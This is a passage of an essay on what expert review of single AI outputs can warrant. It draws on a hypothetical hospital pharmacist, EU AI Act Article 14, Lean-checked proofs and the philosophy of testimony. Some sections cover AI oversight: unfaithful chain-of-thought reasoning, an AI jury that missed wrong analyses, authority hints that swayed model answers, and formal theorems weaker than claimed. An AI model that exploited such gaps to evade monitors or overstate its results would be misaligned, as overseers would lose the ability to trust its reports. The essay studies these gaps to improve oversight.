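# What Expert Review of Individual AI Outputs Can Warrant

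## What expert review of an AI answer is and what is claimed for it

In expert review of an AI output, someone qualified in the subject examines a single answer, draft, classification or proof before other people act on it. The reviewer checks the output against the question and other relevant material, such as a patient's notes, a statute or a set of drawings, and then approves, corrects or rejects it. A sign-off is the recorded approval of one output. The output is then usually accompanied by an oversight claim, a statement such as "checked by a doctor" or "reviewed by our legal team", and people who have never met the reviewer rely on it.

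Expert review varies widely between professions. A radiologist confirms or overrules a model's reading of a scan. A lawyer with an AI-drafted brief has to check whether the cited cases exist and whether the judges held what the draft attributes to them. An engineer may redo a load calculation by another method, and a mathematician may spend weeks checking one proof. AI companies also pay raters to grade answers, but they mostly use the grades for training, and no user is waiting for them.

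The most obvious reason organisations ask for expert review is that models make mistakes and a qualified reader may catch them. According to JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, health care has long had clinicians oversee AI outputs to guard against computational errors.

The public also wants expert review. A British national commission on AI in health care gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, reports broad support for the technology on certain conditions, including "meaningful human oversight". The two doctors who chair the commission write in the foreword to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published by the MHRA, the country's medicines regulator, that patients and carers consistently stressed the same thing. In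 a summary of evidence published by Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, patients expected a human clinician to check and validate clinical decisions involving AI. Health professionals warned of over-reliance on AI at the expense of professional judgement, a risk that applies to the clinicians who would do the checking.

Expert review is also meant to provide accountability. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at TU Dresden, listed accountability and risk reduction among the aims of human oversight in a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Review can provide accountability without reducing risk. A hospital that records who approved each AI answer knows whom to question after an accident, even if that person has never caught an error.

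People often claim much more for review than any of this. One commentator in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

### A pharmacist and her queue

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors ask an AI system questions about drug doses, such as how much of an antibiotic to give a 70-kilogram patient with failing kidneys. A hospital pharmacist reads each answer and approves, corrects or rejects it before it goes back to the doctor.

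Before she sees them, 10% of the answers contain a material error, meaning an error or omission that could change what the doctor does. A tenfold overdose counts, as does failing to mention the kidneys, but a misspelt brand name that every doctor will read correctly does not. The share of outputs with a material error before any review is called the base rate. The 10% is a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and does not describe a real product.

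### Testing, monitoring and training feedback

People use "human review" for several activities that would leave the pharmacist's doctors with quite different assurances.

Before buying the system, the hospital might test the model on 500 dose questions with known answers and count the mistakes. This is one way it could arrive at a figure like 10%. The figure describes the model's performance over questions of that kind, but a doctor cannot use it to tell whether a particular answer is wrong. The pharmacist is there to judge that. ai@cam (2026), a University of Cambridge programme, makes the related point that hospitals need to ask both whether a model is safe and whether these people are using it safely, here, for this purpose.

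In monitoring, someone watches the system in use over weeks or months, perhaps looking only at samples, and steps in when something goes wrong. Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished human approval of an output (the "human in the loop") from monitoring with the possibility of intervening (the "human on the loop"), and both of these from the stop button and from a later examination when an affected person contests a result. EU law also requires the companies that supply high-risk systems to do their own monitoring after sale. The Council of the EU (2026) text of the latest amendments requires the European Commission to publish guidance by September 2027 on plans for this monitoring.

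Training feedback is the easiest of these to mistake for review, because it too involves a person reading an answer and judging it. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, writes that OpenAI relies on hundreds of contractors who read real users' prompts and grade the answers. The grades shape how the model behaves later, but they do not stop a bad answer from reaching the user who asked for it. A company with such a programme could truthfully say that people review its model's answers, and a customer would still not know whether anyone had read the one he received. McClune adds, citing the news site 404 Media, that several of these contractors lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

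An expert's approval of one answer is primarily evidence about that answer. To draw a conclusion about the model, a reader also needs to know how many answers the expert reviewed, how many she rejected, and who selected them. A vendor who displays fifty approved answers without disclosing the rejected ones has shown only that fifty acceptable answers exist. Even when the same question is asked again, the reply is a new case, because the model may word it differently and get a dose wrong.

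### What a reviewer needs in order to be effective

Langer and colleagues report that the computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at the Dagstuhl seminar defined human oversight as a human activity of monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, with the aim of sufficiently mitigating risks. The pharmacist fits this definition because she monitors by reading the answers and intervenes by correcting or withholding them.

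The definition also covers a lot that she does not do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a framework for oversight that separates a task layer (here, answering dose questions) from an oversight layer around it. The framework allows for further layers on top, such as a chief pharmacist spot-checking her approvals.

The seminar's participants named four conditions on which effectiveness depends. All four come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which defines each one.

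Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to understand what the risk is and what would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect, but even an excellent pharmacist cannot judge a dose if she sees the AI's answer without the patient's weight or kidney results.

Causal power means being able to make a real difference. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where everyone ignores the overseer by default. The pharmacist's power to reject an answer is a pseudo-option if her rejection reaches the ward after the nurse has given the injection.

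Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can tedium. The paper gives the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. Reviewing four hundred AI answers about doses in one shift might have the same effect.

Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly, and this can fail without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager whose duty to guard against unfairness in a hiring system conflicts with the duty to invite only the best candidates. They also point out that an overseer who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. A pharmacist whose bonus depends on clearing the queue has a similar problem.

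On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and anyone who also has good intentions is effective. If a hospital puts the pharmacist's name on every approval but gives her no patient data and no time, it has not made her responsible in this sense. When a person is responsible in name only, ai@cam describes the human in the loop as "superficial" governance.

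Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They treat it as something that makes the conditions more likely to hold, and they doubt that an incompetent overseer could be effective.

The list is more useful for designing a review, or for finding out why one failed, than for predicting how well one will work. This is partly because it is slightly circular. Epistemic access includes knowing that a risk is present, so a pharmacist who overlooks a wrong dose lacked access to that error more or less by definition. The list also doesn't specify how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. A hospital that meets all four conditions still has to count how many errors its pharmacist misses.

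Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can threaten the conditions even under good management. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition that describes people using the machine's result as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias is especially likely when the machine performs well, because it is then quite rational to attend to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, this may lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Reading the machine's answer first also anchors the reader, who then tends to notice whatever agrees with it.

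Nine in ten of the AI answers the pharmacist reviews are fine. If an update raised that to ninety-nine in a hundred, she would see fewer bad answers but might well approve a larger share of them.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

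The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Lauber-Rönsberg explained at Dagstuhl. McClune complains that nobody says exactly who the human in the loop is. This is partly fair, but the deployer does have to choose someone who meets those requirements.

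Article 14 does not require anyone to approve outputs one at a time. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift even that rule for police, migration, border and asylum work. A hospital's claim of "human oversight in line with Article 14" therefore does not mean that a pharmacist read each answer.

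The article also does not apply yet. It was due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU's legislators postponed it through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The new dates, in the Council of the EU text, are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Most of the standards are still missing. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists one published so far, on quality management.

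National Law Review places medical devices in the August 2028 group, so that date would apply to the pharmacist's system if it counted as a high-risk medical device. However, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a pending reform of medical device law might take such devices out of the AI Act.

### Putting numbers on the pharmacist

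Suppose the pharmacist reviews 1,000 answers. At a base rate of 10%, 100 contain a material error and 900 are sound. If she rejects or corrects 80 of the 100 bad answers, her catch rate is 80% and her miss rate, the share of bad answers she approves, is 20%. If she also wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 sound answers, her false alarm rate is 5%.

Neither the catch rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. A pharmacist could catch every error by rejecting everything, which would be useless to the doctors, or avoid all false alarms by approving everything.

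A miss rate of 20% means that the reviewer approves 20% of the bad answers, not that 20% of the approved answers are wrong. A doctor holding an approved answer needs to know what share of approved answers are wrong, which also depends on the base rate. The hospital can't get the miss rate from its own records, because its log would show 875 approvals with nothing to distinguish the 20 bad answers among them. Finding the rate takes a deliberate experiment.

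The warrant of a reviewer's sign-off is what it gives people good reason to believe, and how strongly. What they may believe depends on what she undertook to check, which might be only the arithmetic of a dose or also whether the drug suits the patient. How strongly they may believe it depends on her error rates and on the base rate of errors in the AI's answers. If a colleague approves every answer unread, his signature looks the same as hers but carries no warrant, because a tenth of the answers he approves contain a material error, the same share as before his review.

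The hospital says on its website that "every answer is checked by a pharmacist", and its managers could point to a signature for every answer from either shift. A patient about to take the dose and a manager deciding whether to extend the system to other wards both need to know what the pharmacist's approval justifies them in believing, the patient about one answer and the manager about thousands.

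## Deciding what the expert is asked to vouch for

Before the hospital asks how good its pharmacist is, it has to decide what her approval means. Suppose a doctor asks how much of an antibiotic to give a 70-kilogram patient with failing kidneys. The AI system answers 350 mg every 48 hours. It explains that this is 5 mg per kilogram, given less often than usual because of the kidneys, and cites the hospital's own guideline. (The drug and figures are invented.) The pharmacist's approval of this answer could mean any of five things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

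| Claim | What the pharmacist has to do | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| I read it | Read the answer from beginning to end | Anything |
| I found no error in the listed points | Go through a checklist, such as units, arithmetic and maximum daily dose | Anything that is not on the list |
| Each statement matches its source | Open the guideline and the patient's record and compare them with the answer line by line | The guideline is out of date or does not cover failing kidneys |
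| The answer is correct | Work out the right dose and interval for the question, and look for omissions | The doctor's question gave the wrong weight |
| The answer is safe to act on in this case | Check today's kidney results, allergies and other drugs, and whether the ward can give and monitor this dose | Something that nobody recorded, or that changes after she signs |

The work required of the expert increases quickly towards the bottom of the table. A pharmacist who must review four hundred answers in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. That is enough time to read an answer and perhaps complete a short checklist, but not to work out a dose and look up the patient's latest blood results. A hospital that assigns this workload has in effect chosen one of the weaker claims, even if its managers intended a stronger one.

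If a checklist covers only units, arithmetic and maximum dose, an answer that ignores the patient's kidney function can pass every item. A reviewer can learn more from well-chosen checks. In February 2026 a group of physicists published a formula that one OpenAI model had conjectured and another had proved. According to their account, which Roberts (2026) quoted on the discussion forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, they tested the formula by hand with a standard recursion and showed that it has several properties known from theory that aren't obvious from looking at it. A wrong formula would be unlikely to pass all of those tests, so they are decent evidence even for someone who hasn't followed the proof.

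The table orders the claims more by the work they require than by logic, and a stronger claim does not always include the weaker ones. The AI system could give the right dose but cite a guideline that does not exist. The doctor might not care, but a lawyer who files a brief with an invented case is in trouble even if the legal argument is sound. An answer can also be correct for the weight the doctor entered but unsafe because that weight came from an old record. A dose a little below the ideal one is slightly incorrect but can still be safe.

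The hospital should probably choose what the pharmacist vouches for based on what happens after she approves the answer. If the doctor will go through the patient's chart again before prescribing, it may be enough for her to vouch that the answer is correct for the question as asked. If a nurse will give the injection based on the pharmacist's approval, the pharmacist has to vouch that the answer is safe to act on in this case, and the hospital has to give her the patient's record and the time to use it.

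### What reading the answer cannot establish

Suppose the patient once had a severe reaction to this antibiotic. The AI system had access to the note about it, but the answer leaves it out. A pharmacist who can open the record may find the note. If she has only the question and the answer, she can't detect the omission however carefully she checks, because the answer looks the same as one about a patient with no allergy.

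Many AI systems also print their reasoning, which the pharmacist can check as an argument. If the text gives a kidney test result and a rule for lengthening the dosing interval, she can look up both. But she cannot tell from the text whether the system used that rule or reached the dose some other way.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, treat these as separate questions. They call a reasoning step faithful when its content reflects the internal computation that produced the output. They call a behaviour monitorable when someone reading the reasoning or the answer can detect it more accurately than a simple baseline. They also rank what a reader might see by its distance from the computation: the model's internal activations, the raw reasoning, the provider's summary of that reasoning, and the explanation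 on the user's screen. The pharmacist normally sees only the explanation, and the provider may have removed the hedges and self-corrections that would have helped her judge how far to trust the answer.

Their first experiment used analyses of possible security flaws in computer code, written by three language models. A jury of AI models graded each analysis with access to the code and the reference answer. The jury marked only 4 of the 34 wrong analyses as incorrect. One analysis that the jury unanimously accepted claimed that a null character, which marks the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory. Two human reviewers rejected this because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. Reading the reasoning therefore helped the humans find a bad step that the jury had missed, and they didn't need to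 know whether the text reflected the model's real computation.

In the second experiment, a hint attributed to an authority sometimes changed a model's answer to a factual question. On a small set of cases, a monitor could distinguish changed answers from unchanged ones, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor classified the answers correctly, but the experiment did not establish whether the model's written reasoning was the reasoning it actually used.

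Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes an oversight claim should list every link the claim depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. This is useful well beyond monitoring AI reasoning. For "safe to act on in this case", the pharmacist might mark the dosing rule and today's kidney result as supported, and the patient's weight as assumed because it was entered last month and nobody has weighed the patient since. She doesn't need to list how the system actually arrived at the dose, because she is vouching only for the dose, which can be right for this patient even if the process was faulty. The process matters much more to a manager who wants to predict how the system will answer other questions, and one approved answer is poor evidence of how it will answer them.

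### Dividing the work between experts and machines

A program can do some of the checking. It can multiply 5 by 70, compare the result with a table of maximum doses, and confirm that the guideline exists and contains the sentence the answer quotes. The pharmacist still has to judge whether the guideline covers this patient, whether 5 mg per kilogram is the right rule, and whether 70 kilograms is still the right weight.

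Software tests also leave some things for a person to check. If the AI system had written a dose calculator instead of an answer, the hospital could run the calculator on 200 old cases and compare its doses with the ones pharmacists had worked out. Passing would show that the calculator handles those 200 cases, but a person would still have to notice that none of the patients was on dialysis.

In each case the machine compares the output with something a person has specified, and someone has to judge that specification. This is true even in mathematics, which has the strictest mechanical check.

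To have a computer check a proof, a mathematician or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem statement and the proof in a language such as Lean. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. Barring bugs in the kernel (Lean has had one), a successful check means the conclusion follows from the axioms.

Kernel checks can find problems that expert readers missed. About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, over several decades and thousands of journal pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues turned the proof into 43 million lines of Lean. They found an issue in a published argument for one of the component theorems and had to prove that theorem another way.

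The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The post's Lean version covers all natural numbers, which looks right. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles because Lean accepts a false statement as long as nobody tries to prove it.

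Anyone who attempted the proof would notice that error right away. The opposite error, a formal statement weaker than the intended theorem, is more dangerous because the proof succeeds and the computer's report shows no sign of the problem.

A person has to read the statement to find out, which can be a lot of work. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. According to the post, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. A proof is good evidence that the statement isn't false, but less good evidence that it isn't weaker than intended.

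Readers can miss a gap between a paper and its code even when the gap is no secret. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, while its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees a paper and Lean code side by side could easily assume that it does.

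Back-translation can make the human part easier. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which reports AI solutions to nine open conjectures, one model translates the Lean statement into literal English, with instructions to preserve any differences from the original conjecture rather than correct them. A separate model then compares the English with the original and lists discrepancies, such as a missing hypothesis or a changed conclusion. Since AI models do both steps, the list is probably better for showing a mathematician where to look than for replacing one.

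*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes a reporting form that AI assistants must fill in for each theorem. The form records the original statement, the Lean statement with a plain-language version, whether the code compiles, which axioms the proof uses and which gaps remain. The assistant must then choose one of three labels: proved and verified, faithful but still open, or statement needs review. The instructions also forbid the assistant to weaken the statement to get a proof. A hospital could use a similar form for doses, with the results of mechanical checks already filled in and the questions for the pharmacist left blank.

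Checking statements is slow and easy to put off. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) describes a project that connected two large libraries of Lean code to formalise a famous result about symmetry. Guu warns of "semantic debt", which accumulates when people build on definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. The library keeps compiling while its users lose track of which mathematical claims they can rely on. Guu doubts that any tool will remove the need for judgement here, and says the human review "can only be trusted".

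Experts can also be swayed by a computer's approval. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen left open a problem in quantum information theory that an OpenAI model later solved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that he presumed the proof was correct because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization", and that he had not yet had a chance to look at the write-up. His presumption was reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than saying he had read the proof.

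### What the computer and the experts checked in the Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced results on the theory of the strong nuclear force, including a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of that force, exists in four dimensions. Here "exists" means that the theory can be constructed as a well-defined mathematical object. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes manuscripts of this kind as "a form of raw research data" and says that the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for them.

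Five experts took on the review of the Yang–Mills proof: Michael Douglas, David Gross (the chair), Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They had a Lean version and a prose version, and the prose version ran to 1,147 pages according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

The computer checked that the formal theorem follows, so the committee did not need to repeat that work by hand. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that, for a problem like this one, the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In their statement of 3 November, Douglas and colleagues had said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal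 version agreed with the prose.

The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The proof was valid, but proving that theorem was not enough to support the announcement. The committee formulated stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them. A reviewer who had only compiled the code would have seen no sign of the problem and would have approved the first version.

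The experts also judged whether earlier work was fairly credited, which has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". No proof checker tests for this, and an expert who had agreed to vouch only for correctness could have left it out. The committee had set out from the start to review fair attribution as well as correctness. Any organisation that has experts review AI-written research, or most other kinds of AI-written text, has to decide whether the experts should also vouch for attribution.

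The committee had held back the material while it worked, and many people objected. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, so that a result can be published with an account of what it does and does not establish. But it accepts that a group should not set such a policy for itself. Until physicists have discussed the matter, it will release material without delay, and on 25 November it released everything else it had from OpenAI. It marked each item as unassessed, listed the known problems, and stated that the release was not an endorsement. The committee's name is now attached to both a proof it has checked and material it has not, so anyone relying on that name has to check each item's label.

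### Proofs that only people have checked

Most AI answers, including many AI proofs, are not checked by anything like a Lean kernel. When a proof is written in ordinary prose, the expert has to check the steps as well as the statement, because any step can contain a mistake. Xena reports that three of the OpenAI papers that came without Lean code had a sign error and were retracted. A kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on such an error.

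The First Proof project set out to learn how well AI systems can write research-level proofs. In *First Proof* (February 2026), a group of mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research. They already had unpublished answers, which they posted online in encrypted form. They noted that, for now, a human expert has to assess solutions to questions like these.

We can learn little about expert review from that first round, because the organisers did not grade the solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the round as an informal experiment that helped the organisers design the next one. Anthropic (2026), in a roundup of that month's research, reported that OpenAI claimed six of the ten, but this is the company's own count, not a referee's verdict.

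The organisers ran the second round as a proper benchmark between March and June 2026. They tested four AI systems, and two or three mathematicians refereed the proofs. *ProofCouncil* (2026) gives the results for one system. The referees judged its solutions to six of the ten problems correct, with at most minor revisions needed. A seventh solution made partial progress but needed major revisions.

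*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the same referees' reports and gives a harsher-looking count. It excluded one system whose proofs each had many errors. Of the remaining 16 proofs, 3 were correct and 13 were flawed, with 24 errors in total. The two papers counted different sets of proofs, so the figures are hard to compare directly, but part of the difference may come from what the referee is vouching for. A proof that needs a minor revision can count as "correct up to minor revisions" but not as "contains no error". Similarly, the pharmacist could vouch for an answer with a misspelt brand name under the first standard but not the second.

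The paper also added a step to its automatic checking to test whether a proof addresses the assigned problem. An expert reviewing a prose proof still has to answer the question that the Yang–Mills committee faced, as well as check every step.

*Pseudo-Formalization* takes the referees' reports as the ground truth and scores automatic checkers against them, so an error that every referee missed would not count as an error. These results are therefore evidence about the AI systems and the automatic checkers, but not about whether the referees' verdicts were right. Testing the referees would require a more reliable check of the same proofs, such as a Lean version of each.

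One case from outside the challenge offers some evidence that expert approval of a prose proof can hold up. *ProofCouncil* describes another problem, submitted by one of the paper's authors, for which three outside experts judged the AI's result new and its argument "likely correct". The author and the same experts have since "substantially verified" the proof while preparing a publication. This is a single case, and the second check was not independent of the first, but the change of wording shows experts strengthening their claim after more work.

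An expert who checks an AI answer by solving the problem herself can also get it wrong. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues built from unpublished research problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 90% when graded against solutions from the physicists who contributed the problems. Raju's team then gave the model those solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Its output attributed the mistakes to the human solutions instead, and this was mostly correct. The model had answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, and several of the experts' solutions contained subtle errors.

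If the pharmacist calculates 300 mg and the AI system gave 350 mg, at least one of the figures is wrong. She should check her own calculation, or ask a colleague to work the problem from scratch, before she changes the AI system's answer.

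## What a listener may believe on an expert's word

The doctor who asked about the antibiotic now has an answer, 350 mg every 48 hours, which the pharmacist has approved. He can check the multiplication, but he doesn't know how this drug behaves in a patient with failing kidneys, which is why he asked. The patient knows even less. Both have to decide whether the pharmacist's approval is enough reason to believe the dose is right.

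Philosophers call this learning from testimony, by which they mean anything one person tells another, not only evidence in court. They have argued about it since the eighteenth century, mostly using everyday examples such as a stranger who tells you the time, but their positions have quite different implications for what a hospital or a website owes the people who rely on its reviewers.

### Whether the listener needs reasons to trust

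Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's remark that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from what other people report. Hume held that experience has to justify our trust in these reports, and that we believe them because we have usually found them to match the facts. Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to what the listener has seen, remembered and inferred for himself.

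The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines the position more exactly. A listener may believe a speaker only if he has positive reasons to think her testimony reliable, these reasons don't rest on testimony in the end, and nothing he knows defeats them. Some reductionists ask for evidence that people in general tell the truth. This is hard to get, since most of us would have to check Bill's word against Carly's and Carly's against someone else's. Their demand also groups testimony about quantum mechanics with testimony about the speaker's taste in music. Elizabeth Fricker therefore asks instead for reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion.

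Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, thought that people are naturally inclined to believe what others tell them. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) quotes a passage in which he wrote that, without this inclination, most people could not find reasons to believe a thousandth part of what they hear. C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge defend modern versions of Reid's view. Burge's principle is that a person may accept what someone presents as true without any evidence about the speaker, provided he understands it and has no stronger reason to reject it.

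Both sides have awkward cases to explain. A tourist who asks a passer-by the way to his hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, although he knows nothing about her. A three-year-old seems entitled to believe his parents. Fricker has to treat small children as an exception, and the tourist seems to have little evidence. On the other side, if readers have a default right to believe what they read, that right would seem to extend to an anonymous blogger's posts. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of several of the views in this section, imagines finding a notebook dropped by aliens. It appears to be in English and reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be odd.

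The dispute makes no difference for many sign-offs. A doctor who has worked with the pharmacist for six years, and has seen her catch several bad doses, has the reasons Fricker asks for. If he then learns that she had 72 seconds for each answer today, he has a reason for doubt that Burge would also accept.

Burge and Fricker disagree about when a listener may believe a stranger. Suppose a woman reads an AI answer about her medicine on a health website, with a note underneath saying that a doctor reviewed it. She has never heard of the site or the doctor. Under Burge's principle, she may believe the note until something counts against it, so a critic of the site has to supply grounds for suspicion. Under Fricker's standard, she doesn't yet have grounds to believe the note, so the site has to provide them.

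Fricker's standard seems the better one for a label of this kind, whatever we think about the tourist. A default right to believe is reasonable when the listener would notice if something were wrong, and some of its defenders explicitly require him to stay alert. In an example from Goldman's *Experts* (2001), you are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed, and you hear someone name the make and colour of each passing car. You may well be entitled to believe him, until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. The woman reading the website can't make a similar check, because she would see the same line of text whether the doctor spent an hour on the answer or never saw it.

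Both positions are also about whether someone may believe a thing at all. A doctor deciding whether to double-check a dose needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, and neither Hume nor Reid can give him a figure.

### A guarantee or a reliable statement

Other philosophers think this debate leaves out what the speaker does. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran argues that a speaker turns her words into a reason for belief by explicitly taking responsibility for the truth of what her listener believes. Philosophers call this the assurance view. A review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains it with an example. You have a reason to believe there is beer in the fridge if Moran tells you so, and also if you watch him get up from the couch and head for the fridge, obviously after another beer. On Moran's view, only when he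 tells you has he freely taken responsibility for the truth of what you believe.

According to Hinchman, a speaker who tells a listener that it's noon intends him to gain a reason to believe it simply by recognising that intention. She is inviting him to trust her, so he slights her if he has no doubts about her watch and still won't take her word for it. Someone who overhears the remark can ignore it without slighting her. In return, the person she told may ask for her reasons, and may complain that she misled him if she has none.

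This is a good description of what a signature is for. By approving the dose, the pharmacist invites the doctor to rely on her, and she owes him an answer if he asks why it isn't 300 mg. On the same account, a patient who reads the hospital's statement that "every answer is checked by a pharmacist" has the hospital's guarantee but not the pharmacist's, because she hasn't told him anything.

Hinchman does not think an invitation to trust is enough by itself. Trusting a speaker gives the listener no right to believe her if she is untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is good evidence that she is and he ought to have it, even if he doesn't. If a hospital sent a doctor an audit showing that a reviewer misses half of all dosing errors, and he never opened it, he can't defend believing her by saying that he trusted her.

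Lackey's reply to the assurance view is about eavesdroppers. Suppose a nurse at the next desk overhears the pharmacist telling the doctor that the dose is right. The nurse and the doctor know the pharmacist equally well and are equally good at spotting a bluff. The pharmacist has guaranteed nothing to the nurse, but the nurse seems to have as good a reason as the doctor to believe that the dose is right. The guarantee therefore appears to make no difference to whether the belief is well founded. Lackey thinks this depends on whether the statement is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her account as having two requirements: the listener needs enough evidence for his reliance on the speaker not to be irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. Putriningrum's *The Importance of Sincerity* likewise concludes that a speaker's assurance alone is weak support.

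Lackey seems to be right about what a listener may believe, and Hinchman about who may complain. If the dose is wrong, the doctor has a grievance against the pharmacist that the nurse doesn't have. A guarantee might also make the pharmacist check more carefully, because she knows she will have to answer for a mistake. But in that case the guarantee is ordinary evidence that she is careful, and the nurse can use it too.

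### Signing without believing

In Lackey's best-known example, a teacher called Stella teaches her fourth-grade pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She has read the relevant textbooks, but she is a creationist and does not believe it. Since knowing something requires believing it, Stella does not know it herself, but Lackey argues that her pupils can come to know it from her. If so, testimony can give listeners knowledge that the speaker lacks, which many philosophers had denied.

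A pharmacist could be in Stella's position. She might privately think 5 mg per kilogram is too much, because she remembers three patients who did badly on it, but know that the published trials support the hospital's guideline. She checks the answer against the guideline and the patient's record and signs. If Lackey is right, the doctor can learn the correct dose from her. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, would also let the pharmacist state the dose, because she proposes that a proper assertion must be reasonable to believe, not that the speaker must know it. On the assurance view, the doctor has the pharmacist's guarantee, although she is inviting him to trust an answer that she doesn't trust herself.

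Whether she should sign depends a lot on what her approval means. If it means that the answer matches the guideline, her private opinion doesn't prevent her from signing, because she believes the answer does match. If it means that the dose is safe to act on in this case, she would be vouching for something she thinks is false, and the doctor would probably want to hear about the three patients.

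Suppose a colleague with no view about the dose signs because his shift ends in five minutes. He also signs without believing, and he gives the doctor the same guarantee. But Stella would have taught something else if the textbooks had been different, and the pharmacist would have rejected a dose of 3,500 mg, which the colleague would have signed. What the reviewer believes matters less to the doctor than whether she would have refused to sign a wrong answer.

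### Believing without having checked

A reviewer can also sincerely approve an answer without reading it. Suppose an update has made the AI system right 99 times in 100. The pharmacist knows this, believes the new answer for that reason, and approves it unread. Her belief is reasonable and very probably true.

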